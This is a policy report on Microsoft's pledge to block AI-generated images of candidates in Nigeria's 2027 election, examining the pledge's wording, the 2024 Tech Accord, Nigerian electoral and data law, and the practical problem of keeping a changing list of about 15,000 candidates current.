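# Microsoft's plan to block AI images of candidates in Nigeria's 2027 election

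## What Microsoft promised, and the election it concerns

Microsoft has said it will stop its generative AI from making certain images of the candidates in Nigeria's 2027 general election. Dave Leichtman, the company's Senior Director of Global Elections, made the promise on 14 October 2026, during a panel at the AI and Democracy Forum in Abuja. The Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC), which runs Nigeria's federal and state elections, publishes an official list of the candidates for each office. Leichtman said Microsoft would load that list into its system so that generative AI could not produce "unrealistic images of candidates". The Nigerian newspaper Premium Times reported his words, and allAfrica republished the story.

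Microsoft (2026) spells his name Leichtman, though Premium Times printed it as "Liechtman". His U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation speaker biography says he works with election officials worldwide and leads Microsoft's election strategy inside and outside the United States. He is therefore the right person to make such a promise, but he has few people to help him keep it. In Observations' early 2026 podcast episode *Tech and Democracy*, he said that he was "responsible for the whole world" and that he was the only member of his team of about seven who worked solely on elections.

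The promise concerns image generators, which are AI tools that make or alter pictures from a written request, an uploaded photograph or both. In a 2024 reply to the US senator Mark Warner, Microsoft named Bing Image Creator, Microsoft Designer and the chatbot Copilot as its most popular ones for ordinary users. It also sells image generation to other businesses through Azure OpenAI. Press accounts of the Abuja panel do not specify which of these the candidate list would apply to. This omission matters most for Azure OpenAI, because the user may be on another company's app and may not know that Microsoft is involved.

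A person's likeness is their recognisable face, body or voice. A deepfake is an image, audio recording or video, made or altered with AI, that is intended to deceive by showing a real person doing or saying something they did not. Microsoft's guide for voters, *Don’t fall for deepfakes this election*, uses the word more loosely, for any AI-generated image, video or audio recording, "typically used to spread false information". Leichtman, however, said on the podcast that Microsoft reserves the word for malicious use. Imran Khan, in prison during Pakistan's 2024 election, sent speeches to his staff, who made a synthetic video of him delivering them. Leichtman called that a good use of a likeness, but he considered a fake of Kamala Harris giving a speech she never gave plainly a deepfake. The two videos could look equally artificial or equally convincing, because they differ in consent and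 purpose, which viewers cannot see in the video itself.

### The election

Nigerians will elect a president and the members of the National Assembly, the federal parliament, on 16 January 2027. They will elect state governors and the members of the state Houses of Assembly on 6 February, according to an INEC statement in Arise TV's *INEC reschedules presidential election to January 16, governorship polls to February 6*, which gives both dates. The commission had planned the votes for 20 February and 6 March, but brought them forward after a new Electoral Act changed the legal timetable.

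INEC's timetable, published in TVC News' *Full list* (2026), let presidential and National Assembly candidates start campaigning on 19 August 2026, and candidates for state office on 9 September. When Leichtman spoke, the presidential campaign was already eight weeks old and had about three months left, so a list loaded that week could not affect pictures that people had already made.

Joash Amupitan, INEC's chairman, told the forum that Nigeria has over 103 million registered voters and 176,846 polling units, and that INEC's online portal had processed more than 15,000 nominations from 22 parties (Dada, 2026, *INEC Mentions What Will Not Decide Nigeria's 2027 Elections*). Nominations are not the same as final candidates, but the figure suggests there are far more names than the handful a foreign software company would already know.

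The presidential race gets most of the attention. Legit.ng's *Full List* (2026) has 18 candidates. Bola Tinubu, the incumbent, is seeking re-election for the All Progressives Congress (APC). His best-known opponents are Atiku Abubakar of the African Democratic Congress, a former vice president, and Peter Obi of the Nigeria Democratic Congress, a former governor of Anambra State. Seyi Makinde, the governor of Oyo State, is running for the Allied Peoples Movement. Leadership's *2027* lists 19 candidates because it includes one from the New Nigeria Peoples Party, which is not in Legit.ng's list.

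INEC decides which names appear on the candidate list, and the Electoral Act requires it to publish them with addresses and other details. Microsoft therefore needs no permission or secret data to load the list, but it does need INEC to tell it about any changes.

The commission faces considerable distrust. Samson Itodo, who heads Yiaga Africa, the civil society group that organised the forum, told the audience that its latest survey showed Nigerians doubting the credibility of the process and whether their votes would count. Later in October INEC, which is supplying the list of candidates for Microsoft's block, published a preliminary voter register containing photographs that looked AI-generated. INEC's technology director, Lawrence Bayode, blamed registration officers who had misused their logins, according to Legit.ng's *INEC Mentions Those Behind AI-Generated Photos of Voters' Register*.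 A block on images of candidates would not have prevented this.

### One promise in several wordings

Premium Times put "unrealistic images of candidates" in quotation marks, and the phrase is the closest available record of how Leichtman described the pictures. The wording is odd because, taken literally, it means cartoons or fanciful scenes, such as a senator riding a lion, and a filter against those would miss the photograph-like forgeries that people worry about. He probably meant pictures of things that never happened, in which case the block would cover both the forgeries and the fanciful scenes.

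The forum's outcome document seems to describe a narrower promise. According to the Premium Times summary in allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), Microsoft committed to uploading the list to help restrict "misleading synthetic images of candidates" ("synthetic" means AI-made). That wording may not cover an image like the senator on the lion, which nobody would mistake for news. The promise is also weaker, because Leichtman spoke of making sure that the AI "cannot" be used in this way, whereas "help restrict" allows for some failures.

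A third version, the broadest, comes from the article *2027* in the Nigerian daily The Sun. Taiwo-Obalonye (2026) reported there that Microsoft would use the list to restrict image generation involving the people on it. That wording covers images whether or not they are realistic or deceptive, so it includes a flattering portrait for a poster as well as a forged arrest photograph.

The difference in wording would soon matter in practice. Suppose a volunteer for a House of Assembly candidate asks Copilot for a picture of the candidate addressing a large crowd, to print on a leaflet. The Sun's wording would cover the request because the candidate is a listed person. "Unrealistic", meaning something that did not happen, would cover it if there was no such rally. Whether "misleading" covers it depends on what the leaflet says and what its readers assume, and Copilot has no way to determine either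 when the volunteer types the request. All three wordings would cover an opponent's request for a picture of the same candidate in handcuffs, if the picture was convincing.

Leichtman's account of what Microsoft does in other countries favours the broad reading, because it doesn't distinguish misleading pictures from harmless ones. Speaking about Britain on the podcast, he said that during an election "we actively block elections candidates from generation on our systems". He said Microsoft would load the candidate lists for the Scottish and Welsh parliaments once the filing deadlines had passed. Outside an election, he said, there is a free-speech case for letting people make videos, including satire, of Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister. But if a general election were called and Starmer stood in it, Microsoft would block generation on his name until the election was over.

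A few months earlier, then, the same official described what sounds like the same procedure, though he was speaking loosely and about Britain, so his remarks do not prove what Microsoft will do in Nigeria. The most likely explanation of the Nigerian wordings is that he had this time-limited block on candidates in mind and used "unrealistic" and "misleading" to convey its purpose. If so, the block is wider than either adjective suggests and wider than Leichtman's own definition of a deepfake, and a Nigerian candidate who wanted to do what Imran Khan did would have to use another company's tools.

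The reports also disagree about timing. Premium Times quoted Leichtman telling INEC that "you just finalised the candidate list this weekend", while The Sun quoted him as saying that Microsoft would take the list "when it is finalised". The dates support Premium Times. *2027 Election* (Yusuf, 2026) reported that INEC published its final list on Saturday 10 October, four days before the panel. *Tinubu, Obi, Atiku, Others In As INEC Releases Final Lists of Candidates* (Awurumibe, 2026) confirms the date and adds that the list covered all four kinds of contest, from the presidency down to the state assemblies. Leichtman may well have said both things on the same day. The Sun's version also proved partly right, because INEC later removed several candidates for state office from the list it had called final. Neither report states whether Microsoft plans to load the list once or keep it current,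 although on the podcast Leichtman spoke of a "constant update of candidate lists" with the British and other commissions.

### The other offers

Leichtman presented the candidate list in Abuja along with several other measures. He said that Microsoft has a channel for reporting misleading election content and unauthorised use of a candidate's likeness, and that the company can remove offending material. Microsoft had already offered British candidates a web page for reporting deepfakes of themselves before the 2024 general election, and its *Protecting the polls in the era of AI and deepfakes* describes a similar page, where the company can "investigate and take action". The candidate list is meant to prevent an image from being made, whereas the reporting channel deals with an image only after it exists and somebody has noticed it. Microsoft can delete material only from services it runs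 itself, not from somebody's phone or a rival's network.

He also offered to send someone to a local election situation room, where organisations watch for threats in real time during the election. He said that Microsoft was "100 per cent willing" if invited, and that he had done the same job himself in the United States and Canada. This could be useful because a person in the room can pass a suspicious picture to Microsoft's analysts within minutes, and can hear from Nigerians about local rumours that no one at the company's headquarters would recognise.

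Leichtman said that Microsoft's chatbots would describe candidates and compare their positions but would not recommend one over another. They would treat INEC as the authoritative source on when, where and how to vote. These rules apply to the text that chatbots such as Copilot produce, so they would not stop a forged photograph of a candidate, made elsewhere, from spreading on WhatsApp.

He presented the block on images as part of a commitment technology companies made in 2024 in the Tech Accord, a voluntary agreement on deceptive AI in elections. He also argued that deepfakes might influence elections less than people fear, citing American research suggesting that voters may distrust candidates more when they know those candidates have shared AI-made media.

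Adewolu Adene, Google's head of government affairs and public policy for West Africa, also spoke at the forum, about finding harmful content after people have uploaded it. He said that language diversity and a shortage of training data still make such content hard to detect in Nigerian languages, and that it would be "deceitful" to claim that Google had a perfect solution.

### What has followed

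INEC co-convened the forum, which ran from 14 to 16 October with support from Microsoft, Google, TikTok and other organisations. The organisers issued the outcome document on 20 October, according to a Daily Trust report on allAfrica (2026). Most of the document concerns INEC, which committed to finishing a framework for its own use of AI and to keeping humans in charge of decisions. The participants also urged technology platforms to label AI-generated political content, moderate Nigerian languages better and respond quickly when someone impersonates a candidate.

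Microsoft's promise is in writing, but only in the closing statement of a conference that Microsoft supported. Neither newspaper's account of the statement gives a date for loading the list, describes the block or names anyone who would check it. The participants recommended verifying technology vendors' claims, but only about the systems that handle votes and results. In Brazil, by contrast, Microsoft signed a memorandum with the electoral court that runs until July 2027, Jornal do Comércio reported in *TSE e Microsoft assinam parceria para combate à desinformação* (2026).

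News and web searches on 6 December 2026 found no statement from Microsoft or INEC that the list had gone into Microsoft's systems. On 28 November, *Check. Recheck. Vote*, Microsoft's page on AI for voters, still addressed Americans and did not mention Nigeria. DW's *Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation* reports that Amupitan announced an INEC unit to monitor AI-related threats and detect deepfakes.

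This silence is weak evidence that nothing has happened, because Microsoft could have loaded the list in October without telling anyone. An outsider could check by asking Copilot for pictures of candidates. A refusal to draw Tinubu would prove little, since a company might well block a sitting president even if he wasn't on the list. An obscure candidate for a state assembly would make a better test, especially if Copilot had drawn the same person before October.

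## The written commitments and laws behind the promise

In Abuja, Leichtman linked the candidate list to the 2024 Tech Accord. The accord doesn't require its 27 signatories to block AI images of candidates, so INEC can't cite it as a basis for demanding a block. It is also weaker than Leichtman's account of it in several other ways.

### What the companies signed

The companies announced the accord on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of heads of state, military officials and diplomats. By then, OPB reported in *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024), an apparent AI imitation of President Biden had discouraged Democrats from voting in New Hampshire's primary, and a fake recording in Slovakia had purported to show a leading candidate claiming to rig the vote. Twenty companies signed at first, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign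 voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024), and seven more joined later.

The signatories published the text on the website of the AI Elections Accord, as *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024). It defines deceptive AI election content as "convincing AI-generated audio, video, and images" of either of two kinds. The first deceptively fakes or alters the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key people in an election. The second gives voters false information about when, where and how they can vote. The companies then made eight commitments:

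1. Develop technology that reduces the risk, chiefly by identifying realistic AI-made images or certifying where a file came from.
2. Assess their AI models to understand how people might misuse them for this purpose.
3. Seek to detect deceptive election content on their own distribution platforms.
4. Seek to "appropriately address" the content they detect there.
5. Share good practice with one another, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals.
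6. Tell the public how they deal with such content.
7. Keep consulting civil society groups and academics.
8. Support public education about the risks.

None of the accord's eight commitments requires a company to refuse a request for a picture. The closest provision is the first of seven general goals, "prevention", which the text describes as researching, investing in "and/or" deploying reasonable precautions against the making of deceptive content. A company that only funded research would meet that goal. Blocking every candidate by name therefore goes further than the accord requires. That is to Microsoft's credit, but it also means that Microsoft could have dropped the block in 2024 without breaking its commitments to the other signatories.

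The accord also leaves out AI models meant mainly for business customers. That probably excludes Azure OpenAI.

### Leichtman's account of the accord

The accord does not require companies to remove content that uses a candidate's or election official's likeness without authorisation, although Premium Times, in the report on allAfrica, paraphrased Leichtman as saying that it does. Its fourth commitment is to seek to address deceptive content "appropriately", and the examples it gives are publishing a policy and adding context so that viewers can tell a realistic image is AI-made. A platform that labelled a forged photograph of Peter Obi and left it online could reasonably claim to have complied. The signatories also agreed to take care over satire and political expression, which would sometimes be a reason to leave an image up.

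The accord's definition depends on deception and does not use authorisation as a test either. It leaves out an obvious cartoon of a candidate who never agreed to it, but it could cover a convincing video that a campaign made of its own candidate, with the candidate's consent, addressing a crowd that never gathered. The commitment extends only to material that is on a company's distribution platform and intended for the public, which probably excludes a picture that people forward in a private WhatsApp group.

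Leichtman may have been describing what Microsoft does in practice, and the word "requires" in the article is the reporter's. But the accord gives candidates no basis for demanding that a platform take down an unauthorised image.

He also said that "all the platforms agreed to it". This is nearly right for the big social networks. The Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Snap, TikTok and X, along with AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Stability AI. But it does not list Telegram, the popular image generator Midjourney, or xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot. Several of the 27 signatories are security or chip companies that have no platform where a voter might see a fake. Another signatory, the non-profit TrueMedia, which ran a deepfake detector, closed in January 2025.

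The accord's term is a bigger problem. The companies made all eight commitments "through 2024", and the AI Elections Accord's page *The Commitments* still had those words in April 2025. Around the anniversary of the signing, Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity* described the one-year term as ending and called for something more lasting. The Munich Security Conference held a roundtable that month, where 25 people from technology companies, governments, universities and civil society discussed the accord and the future of AI in elections. Its page *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* records that meeting but no extension.

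Leichtman told the forum that "we have maintained that commitment for the last two and a half years" and said they intend to continue. That may well be true of Microsoft, which would mean the company has voluntarily kept to an expired agreement. But Leichtman cannot commit Google or TikTok to doing the same.

The accord also covers only "convincing" fakes, not the fanciful scenes that Leichtman's "unrealistic images" could include. We therefore can't determine from the accord which images the Nigerian block is supposed to stop.

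### Microsoft's own rule

Microsoft's own policy is a better basis for the promise. It "prohibits the creation or dissemination of deceptive generative AI election content", as corporate vice-president Teresa Hutson quoted it in Microsoft's 2024 letter to Senator Warner. That includes audio, video and images that deceptively fake or alter a candidate's appearance, voice or actions. The wording closely follows the accord's, but it covers making a fake as well as spreading it. It also omits "convincing", so a clumsy forgery can break the rule too.

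The rule has also outlasted the accord. In January 2026, Microsoft's public policy page still listed it under its own heading, with the same prohibition on creating and spreading such content. The policy is global, so it applies in Nigeria without a special announcement.

But it is a rule for Microsoft's users. Someone who makes a forged arrest photograph with Copilot breaks it, and Microsoft may act against that person. The rule includes no promise that Copilot will refuse the request. About refusals, Hutson wrote only that the company had put guardrails in its products that "limit" the risk of people generating deceptive content about candidates. The letter does not mention candidate lists.

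Hutson gave Warner incomplete answers to two questions that matter for Nigeria. He asked whether Microsoft's licence terms require companies that build its technology into their own products to attach content credentials, the signed data that records how a file was made. Hutson replied that Microsoft adds them to images from its consumer tools and from Azure OpenAI, but she didn't address the licence terms. Warner also asked whether Microsoft would join a common database of offending content. She described existing databases for child abuse and terrorist material, which work because companies agree on what belongs in them, but did not commit to one for election fakes. Without one, a forgery that Microsoft deletes from LinkedIn can be posted on another network an hour later with nothing to identify it.

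The letter also describes Microsoft's reporting portal for candidates, a web page called "Microsoft-2024 Elections". Campaigns could use it on a candidate's behalf, and any user could use it to report false information about how, when or where to vote. By September 2024, Microsoft was describing the portal in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* as open to election authorities too, so a body like INEC could have used it. Hutson gave no deadline for a response and no standard of proof.

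It is harder to tell where a Nigerian candidate should report a fake now. In May 2026, *Navigating campaigns in the era of AI*, Microsoft's main page for political campaigns, offered training, secure email, protection against hacking and a link to a support team, but didn't list a portal for reporting fakes. The portal may still exist elsewhere on the company's site, and Microsoft has a general abuse report form that anyone can use. Still, a candidate for a state assembly who finds a forgery three days before the vote needs a reporting address that is easy to find.

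### Outside reviews of the accord

Critics doubted from the start that anyone could hold the signatories to their pledges. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, called them "entirely unenforceable" in 2024. Three months after the signing, CyberScoop reported that policymakers and researchers had not seen enough concrete action from the major companies.

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), published a year after the signing, is the fullest review. It rated each company on each commitment, based on the three occasions when companies could report progress: Warner's letter, the accord's website and a direct request from the Brennan Center. While 85 per cent of the companies gave Warner some information, fewer than half responded on either of the other occasions. Across all three, the companies addressed on average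 only about two thirds of their commitments. Microsoft did better than most, as one of six companies that reported every time.

A good rating, however, shows only that a company reported fully. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that its researchers assumed good faith and took every written claim as true. They had little choice, because the accord gave outsiders no right to audit the companies and set no common measures of progress.

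In its September 2024 update, Microsoft reported more than 150 training sessions for political stakeholders in 23 countries, with more than 4,700 participants. A few months later Matt Masterson, its director of information integrity, wrote to the Brennan Center that the company had held "hundreds" of sessions in more than 20 countries for over 3,000 people. The later participant count is lower. The two counts may cover different kinds of training, since Masterson was writing about parties and campaigns, but outsiders cannot reconcile them.

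According to Masterson's reply, which the Brennan Center (2025) published with those of other companies, Microsoft ran its public awareness campaign in the European Union, Britain, France and the United States. Its plans for further training of election authorities include Africa, and it supported WITNESS, a human rights group that trained journalists and fact-checkers before Ghana's 2024 election. These activities are worthwhile, but they fall under the accord's commitments to consult and educate, and they don't show how well Microsoft's image generators refuse requests.

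Just Security suggested that AI companies publish the kind of detail expected of social networks under the Santa Clara Principles, a set of transparency standards. This includes how often a company enforces a policy and how accurate its automated decisions are. The approach would suit a candidate block in Nigeria, where Microsoft could report how many requests it refused because of the candidate list and how many of those refusals were mistakes. The accord does not require Microsoft to publish either number.

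### What Nigerian law punishes

Nigeria's main law on the subject is the *Electoral Act, 2026*, in force since 18 February 2026. None of its 156 section headings mentions AI, but several of its offences could apply to someone who uses a deepfake of a candidate in the campaign.

| Section | What it punishes | Penalty for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | Campaigning, by a party, aspirant or candidate, with abusive language likely to hurt religious or ethnic feelings, or with slander or innuendo likely to provoke violence | Up to ₦5 million, or 12 months in prison |
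| 100 | Circulating any material for or against a party or candidate on polling day or in the 24 hours before it | ₦3 million to ₦5 million, six months in prison, or both |
| 127(b) | Publishing a false statement that a candidate has withdrawn, knowingly or recklessly | Up to ₦200,000, six months in prison, or both |
| 127(c) | Publishing a false statement about a candidate's character or conduct to harm their chances or help a rival, without reasonable grounds for believing it | Up to ₦200,000, six months in prison, or both |
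| 132(c) | Using a "fraudulent device or contrivance" to stop a voter from voting freely | ₦2 million, or three years in prison |

Section 127 fits the problem best. A cloned voice announcing that Atiku Abubakar had left the race would come under paragraph (b), and a forged photograph of him in handcuffs under paragraph (c). A prosecutor would first have to persuade the court that a picture counts as a "statement", which the Act does not define. That should be easy if the picture has a caption and harder if it has none. People who forwarded the photograph would have a defence if they did so because they reasonably believed it was real. The section also leaves out most flattering fakes, such as a picture of a candidate with a large crowd that never existed, though Microsoft's block might stop these.

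The maximum fine for lying about a candidate is 2 per cent of what the Act allows a candidate for ward councillor in Abuja to spend. The minimum fine for circulating campaign material on polling day, even if it is true, is 15 times as high. If a fake appears on the eve of the vote, when there is least time to correct it, INEC's lawyers might therefore do better to prosecute whoever circulated it for the timing rather than for the lie.

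All these offences concern people who publish, circulate, campaign or interfere with voters. Someone who asks Copilot for a forged photograph and shows it to nobody has probably committed none of them. Microsoft would be hard to prosecute for supplying the picture, since giving an image to one user does not ordinarily count as publishing a statement under the Act. A social network that spreads the image to thousands of people fits the wording of section 100 more closely, because that section applies to any "electronic medium" that circulates campaign material.

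The Cybercrimes Act also targets people who spread fakes. INEC relied on it in April 2026, after a dispute over an X account attributed to its chairman. In *INEC Chairman Has No Account on X, Disregard Partisan Fabrication*, Oketola (2026) wrote for the commission that identity theft and spreading deepfakes are crimes under the Act, and that those responsible would be prosecuted. This is INEC's interpretation in a press statement, and a court might read the Act more narrowly. Even on INEC's reading, the offence is spreading a deepfake, and a company whose software produced the file has not necessarily spread it.

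The Data Protection Act of 2023 applies more directly to AI companies, because it regulates organisations that handle personal data, and a recognisable face is personal data. A candidate could argue that Microsoft had no lawful basis for processing their face to make a forgery, and could complain to the Nigeria Data Protection Commission. The country's data protection and electoral authorities have both raised concerns about AI disinformation, according to Financial Nigeria's *Nigeria faces its first ‘deepfake election’, new report warns*. But a complaint would concern an image that already exists, and the Act's general duties about personal data do not amount to an order to refuse every request that names a candidate.

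Nigerian law therefore gives prosecutors some ways to punish the person who spreads a fake, but these three Acts do not clearly require AI companies to prevent one. *The Algorithm and the Ballot Box*, a 2026 study, warned that the country was unprepared for AI in this election, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria heads into 2027 election worried about AI, report warns it’s unprepared*. The study combined a survey of 829 Nigerians with a review of the law and platform policies.

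Microsoft has not made such a duty a priority in its lobbying either. In *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content*, a 2024 Microsoft white paper addressed mainly to American lawmakers, company president Brad Smith singled out three ideas: a law against deepfake fraud, compulsory labelling of AI-made content, and updated laws on sexual images. Only the labelling proposal would put a new obligation on companies that make image generators, and labelling a forgery does not prevent it from being made.

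### If Microsoft does not keep the promise

INEC would struggle to enforce the promise in court. Leichtman told the forum that he had "offered" to load the list. Under Nigerian contract law, which derives from English law, courts generally enforce a promise only when the other side gives something in return, and INEC appears to have given Microsoft nothing except a list that it had to publish anyway. Section 151 of the Electoral Act allows INEC to issue regulations, and section 99 requires candidates and parties to follow its campaign rules. INEC could use those powers to require campaigns to label AI-made images or to ban fakes of opponents. Its legal authority to tell an American software company how to run an image generator would be much weaker.

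A candidate has even fewer options against Microsoft. Only INEC's lawyers, or lawyers it appoints, can prosecute under the Electoral Act, so a candidate who finds a forgery must persuade INEC to take up the case while it is busy running the election. A losing candidate can challenge the result, but only by showing that corrupt practices or breaches of the Act made the election invalid, or that the winner did not have most of the lawful votes. A petition based on Microsoft's failure to load a list would fall outside those grounds and carry penalties of at least ₦10 million for the petitioner and at least ₦5 million for their lawyer.

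Getting a fake taken down is more realistic. At a 2026 meeting of regulators, Nigeria's information technology agency, NITDA, presented an election situation room and direct channels for raising problems with technology platforms, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Lagos Meeting of Nigerian Regulators on Information Integrity* (2026). The National Human Rights Commission has an automated complaints system. A candidate could use these and also report the image to Microsoft and the network carrying it. Keeping the original file would help, because its content credentials may show that a Microsoft tool made it, which would be the best available proof that the block had failed. A screenshot would normally lose those credentials.

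INEC can do more before the vote than after it. It could ask Microsoft to confirm in writing when it loaded the list, which products check it and who will receive corrections. It could then test the tools itself and publish the results because, as the Brennan Center argued, public scrutiny makes breaking a promise more damaging to a company's reputation. Brazil's electoral court already has a signed memorandum with Microsoft, so INEC's request would not be unusual.

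## Who is on the list, and which lawful images a block would stop

INEC published its list of presidential and National Assembly candidates for the 2027 election on 12 September 2026, and its list for governors and state Houses of Assembly on 10 October. Naija News' *INEC Clarifies Omission Of Pantami, Adebutu, Other Candidates* (2026) and other outlets reported both dates from an INEC statement and timetable. Some newspapers described the October publication as if it covered every office for the first time. When Leichtman said in Abuja that INEC had finalised the list that weekend, he was right only about the state races, since the names of Tinubu, Atiku and Obi had been public for a month.

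Microsoft could have started even earlier. INEC published the personal particulars of the people nominated for federal offices on 1 August, and for state offices on 29 August, according to Naija News' *INEC Reveals Parties That Does Not Have Presidential Candidates* (2026). Both dates fell before the campaigns for those offices began. The final lists came after, so a company that waits for them leaves candidates uncovered for the first 24 days of the presidential campaign and the first 31 days of the state campaigns. Using the August particulars would have meant blocking images of some people who later withdrew or whom their parties replaced, which seems a minor drawback.

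### Names, offices and numbers

On 6 October, INEC's chairman, Joash Amupitan, said how many people the parties had nominated for each office, including running mates. *Tinubu, Atiku, Obi, 15 Others Make INEC’s Final List of Presidential Candidates* (Akinwale, 2026) had already reported the totals on the final federal list.

| Office | People nominated | People on the final list |
|---|---|---|
| President and vice-president | 36 | 36 |
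| Senate | 1,313 | 1,304 |
| House of Representatives | 3,547 | 3,560 |
| Governor and deputy governor | 936 | not reported |
| State Houses of Assembly | 9,692 | not reported |
| Total | 15,524 | not reported |

Naija News printed the Senate nominations as 313, evidently a slip for 1,313, because only the larger figure produces the total that Amupitan gave later. The final House figure is Akinwale's 4,864 National Assembly candidates minus the Senate candidates. It is slightly higher than the number of House nominations, so one of the two counts must be slightly wrong.

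On 1 December Amupitan told party leaders that 15,524 candidates would contest the election, according to Nigerian Tribune's *INEC cleans up 2.4 million invalid entries from voter register*. He had given the same figure for nominations in October, before INEC finished removing and restoring names, so it is probably not a new count of candidates. A safe estimate is that Microsoft has to handle about 15,000 names. More than six in ten of them belong to state assembly candidates, and only 36 to people on presidential tickets.

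The list very probably contains no photographs. INEC's *Final List of Candidates for National Elections* (2024), which covers the 2023 vote, has columns for constituency, party, position, name, disability, age, gender, qualifications and remarks, but none for a picture. *INEC unveils final list of presidential candidates for 2027 election* (Ajayi, 2026) describes much the same details in the new list and mentions no photographs. INEC separately publishes the candidates' own forms, which contain educational qualifications and other information (Oliji, *INEC Publishes Candidates’ Credentials For 2027 Polls*), but Leichtman offered to load only the list.

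Microsoft would therefore receive text without photographs. If it also wanted to recognise candidates' faces in photographs users upload, it would have to find pictures of some 15,000 people elsewhere. It could easily find pictures of Tinubu, but would have difficulty finding them for a first-time candidate in a rural state constituency.

The text needs some cleaning. In the 2023 list the president appears as "TINUBU BOLA AHMED", with his surname first. Some entries include a title such as "SEN." or "ENGR", and one surname has a zero in place of the letter O. A Labour Party candidate for the Senate is listed only as Sani Ahmed, a name that many other Nigerians share. A crude block on that name could stop someone from making a birthday card for an uncle who shares it.

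### Changes to the final lists

INEC calls both lists final, but it has changed them since. NALTF's *INEC to Release Final List of Presidential, NASS Candidates September 12* (2026) explains that the law requires a final list at least 60 days before the vote. INEC published the federal list 126 days before, which gives companies more time to load the names but also leaves more time for courts to alter them.

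The largest changes so far followed a Supreme Court judgment of 24 September. The court upheld a rule that parties must submit their membership registers to INEC before holding primaries, and that a party that misses the deadline cannot field candidates. INEC applied the judgment to the state list, leaving out candidates whose parties it said had not complied, but not to the federal list, which it had already published. As a result, Peter Obi's party kept its presidential candidate but lost its candidates for governor in Kano and Kaduna, according to a Daily Trust report on allAfrica.

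The best-known person missing from the October list was Isa Pantami, a former communications minister standing for governor of Gombe State. The Guardian Nigeria's *INEC unveils 2027 governorship candidates as Bago, Pantami enter race* shows that he was in the particulars published in August. Parties could challenge omissions until 24 October. INEC received 130 petitions about the state races and accepted 66, 41 for governorships and 25 for state assemblies, according to Akinwale (2026), in *INEC and Controversies Around Candidates’ Clearance for 2027 Polls*. On 29 October, INEC announced it was restoring those candidates. It also removed some people it had listed on 10 October because they were not on their parties' registers or had broken other nomination rules.

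Akinwale reported that Pantami appeared to be back on the list, but that the status of Ladi Adebutu, who wants to be governor of Ogun State, was still unclear. According to Legit.ng, INEC cleared other candidates only subject to pending court cases. The federal list has also changed, since INEC's website (2026) carries an "updated list" of Senate candidates dated 31 October. If Microsoft loaded the state list on the day Leichtman spoke, its copy was out of date 15 days later.

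Late changes to candidate lists are normal in Nigeria, so Microsoft should expect more in January. After INEC published its final lists for the 2023 election, courts ordered it to alter nominations for every kind of office except the presidency and vice-presidency, according to its *Amended List of Candidates Pursuant to Court Orders*. INEC's *2024 Off-Cycle Election Update* shows that it also replaced the list for Ondo State's 2024 governorship election after a Court of Appeal order issued only days before the vote.

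Atiku Abubakar's position is harder to handle, because he could lose his place and regain it before polling day. On 5 November Justice Peter Lifu of the Federal High Court ruled that the leaders of Atiku's party, the African Democratic Congress (ADC), had taken office unlawfully. Those leaders had organised the primary that chose him. Premium Times, republished by allAfrica, reported that the court had voided the candidacies of Atiku and all the party's other candidates. However, according to The Rio Times' *Party Rival Gives Nigeria Poll Body 24 Hours* (2026), the certified orders void what the party's leaders had done since July 2025 but do not name Atiku or require INEC to remove anybody.

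The party appealed. Atiku and his running mate, Rotimi Amaechi, were still on INEC's portal when Yusuf (2026) checked it on 18 November for *INEC Takes Tentative Decision on Retaining Atiku on Final List*. A rival claimant to the party's leadership then asked INEC to cancel the candidates. In early December an INEC official said Atiku's name would stay until the Court of Appeal ruled, according to Dada in *INEC Explains Delay in Deciding Atiku’s 2027 Candidacy Under ADC*.

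### What Microsoft must do when a name changes

When INEC adds a candidate, Microsoft has to find out, load the name and make sure every product using the list has the new version. Finding out may take the longest. INEC's October statement gave the number of people it had restored but not their names, which it said would appear in the updated list on its website. So either Microsoft has to compare each new list with the last one or INEC has to send it the changes. Leichtman has described constant updates with other countries' commissions, and Nigeria would need the same.

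Removals require more judgment. Once someone is definitely out of the race, there is less reason to block pictures of them and more reason to allow satire. But someone INEC has just removed may be in court trying to get back on the list, which makes them an attractive target for forgeries. A forged picture of Pantami conceding defeat would have been just as damaging during the 19 days when he was off the list. Keeping a removed name blocked until the appeals end, or until polling day, would stop lawful pictures for a few more weeks, but lifting the block too early could expose a candidate whom a court later restores.

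This approach would also keep Microsoft out of Nigerian party politics. In Ogun, Adebutu's party accused the ruling party of pressing INEC to leave him out, Yusuf reported. The accusation may be false, but if Microsoft withdrew its protection at once, it would appear to be taking a side. It would also have appeared to take a side if it had dropped Atiku because of the first headlines in November, while INEC still listed him. In Oyo State, a would-be candidate for governor says somebody forged his signature on a withdrawal letter so that his party could replace him. Microsoft can't settle that dispute and doesn't need to, because it can block pictures of both men.

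Each version of the list should have a date. If a forgery of a candidate appears in January, INEC will want to know whether the filter failed or Microsoft had never added the candidate's name to the list, since the two problems have different remedies.

### People the list leaves out

Even a complete and current list would cover only candidates. According to the Premium Times summary on allAfrica, the forum's outcome document warned of AI-generated electoral announcements, but the Microsoft commitment it recorded concerned only images of candidates. The most useful person to depict in a false announcement about the vote is Amupitan, who is not a candidate. A convincing picture of him signing a postponement notice could keep supporters of every party at home.

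In Abuja, Leichtman spoke of taking down unauthorised fakes of election officials as well as candidates, but he offered to load only the candidate list, allAfrica reported. INEC could easily close this gap by sending Microsoft a second, much shorter list of its national commissioners and the heads of its state offices.

Party leaders are also outside the list unless they are standing themselves. Two factions now claim to lead the ADC, so some people would believe a fake image of either faction's leader with a letter withdrawing Atiku. Judges are similarly unprotected. While the Court of Appeal considers the case, a forged photograph of one of its judges dining with a politician could discredit the ruling, whichever way it went.

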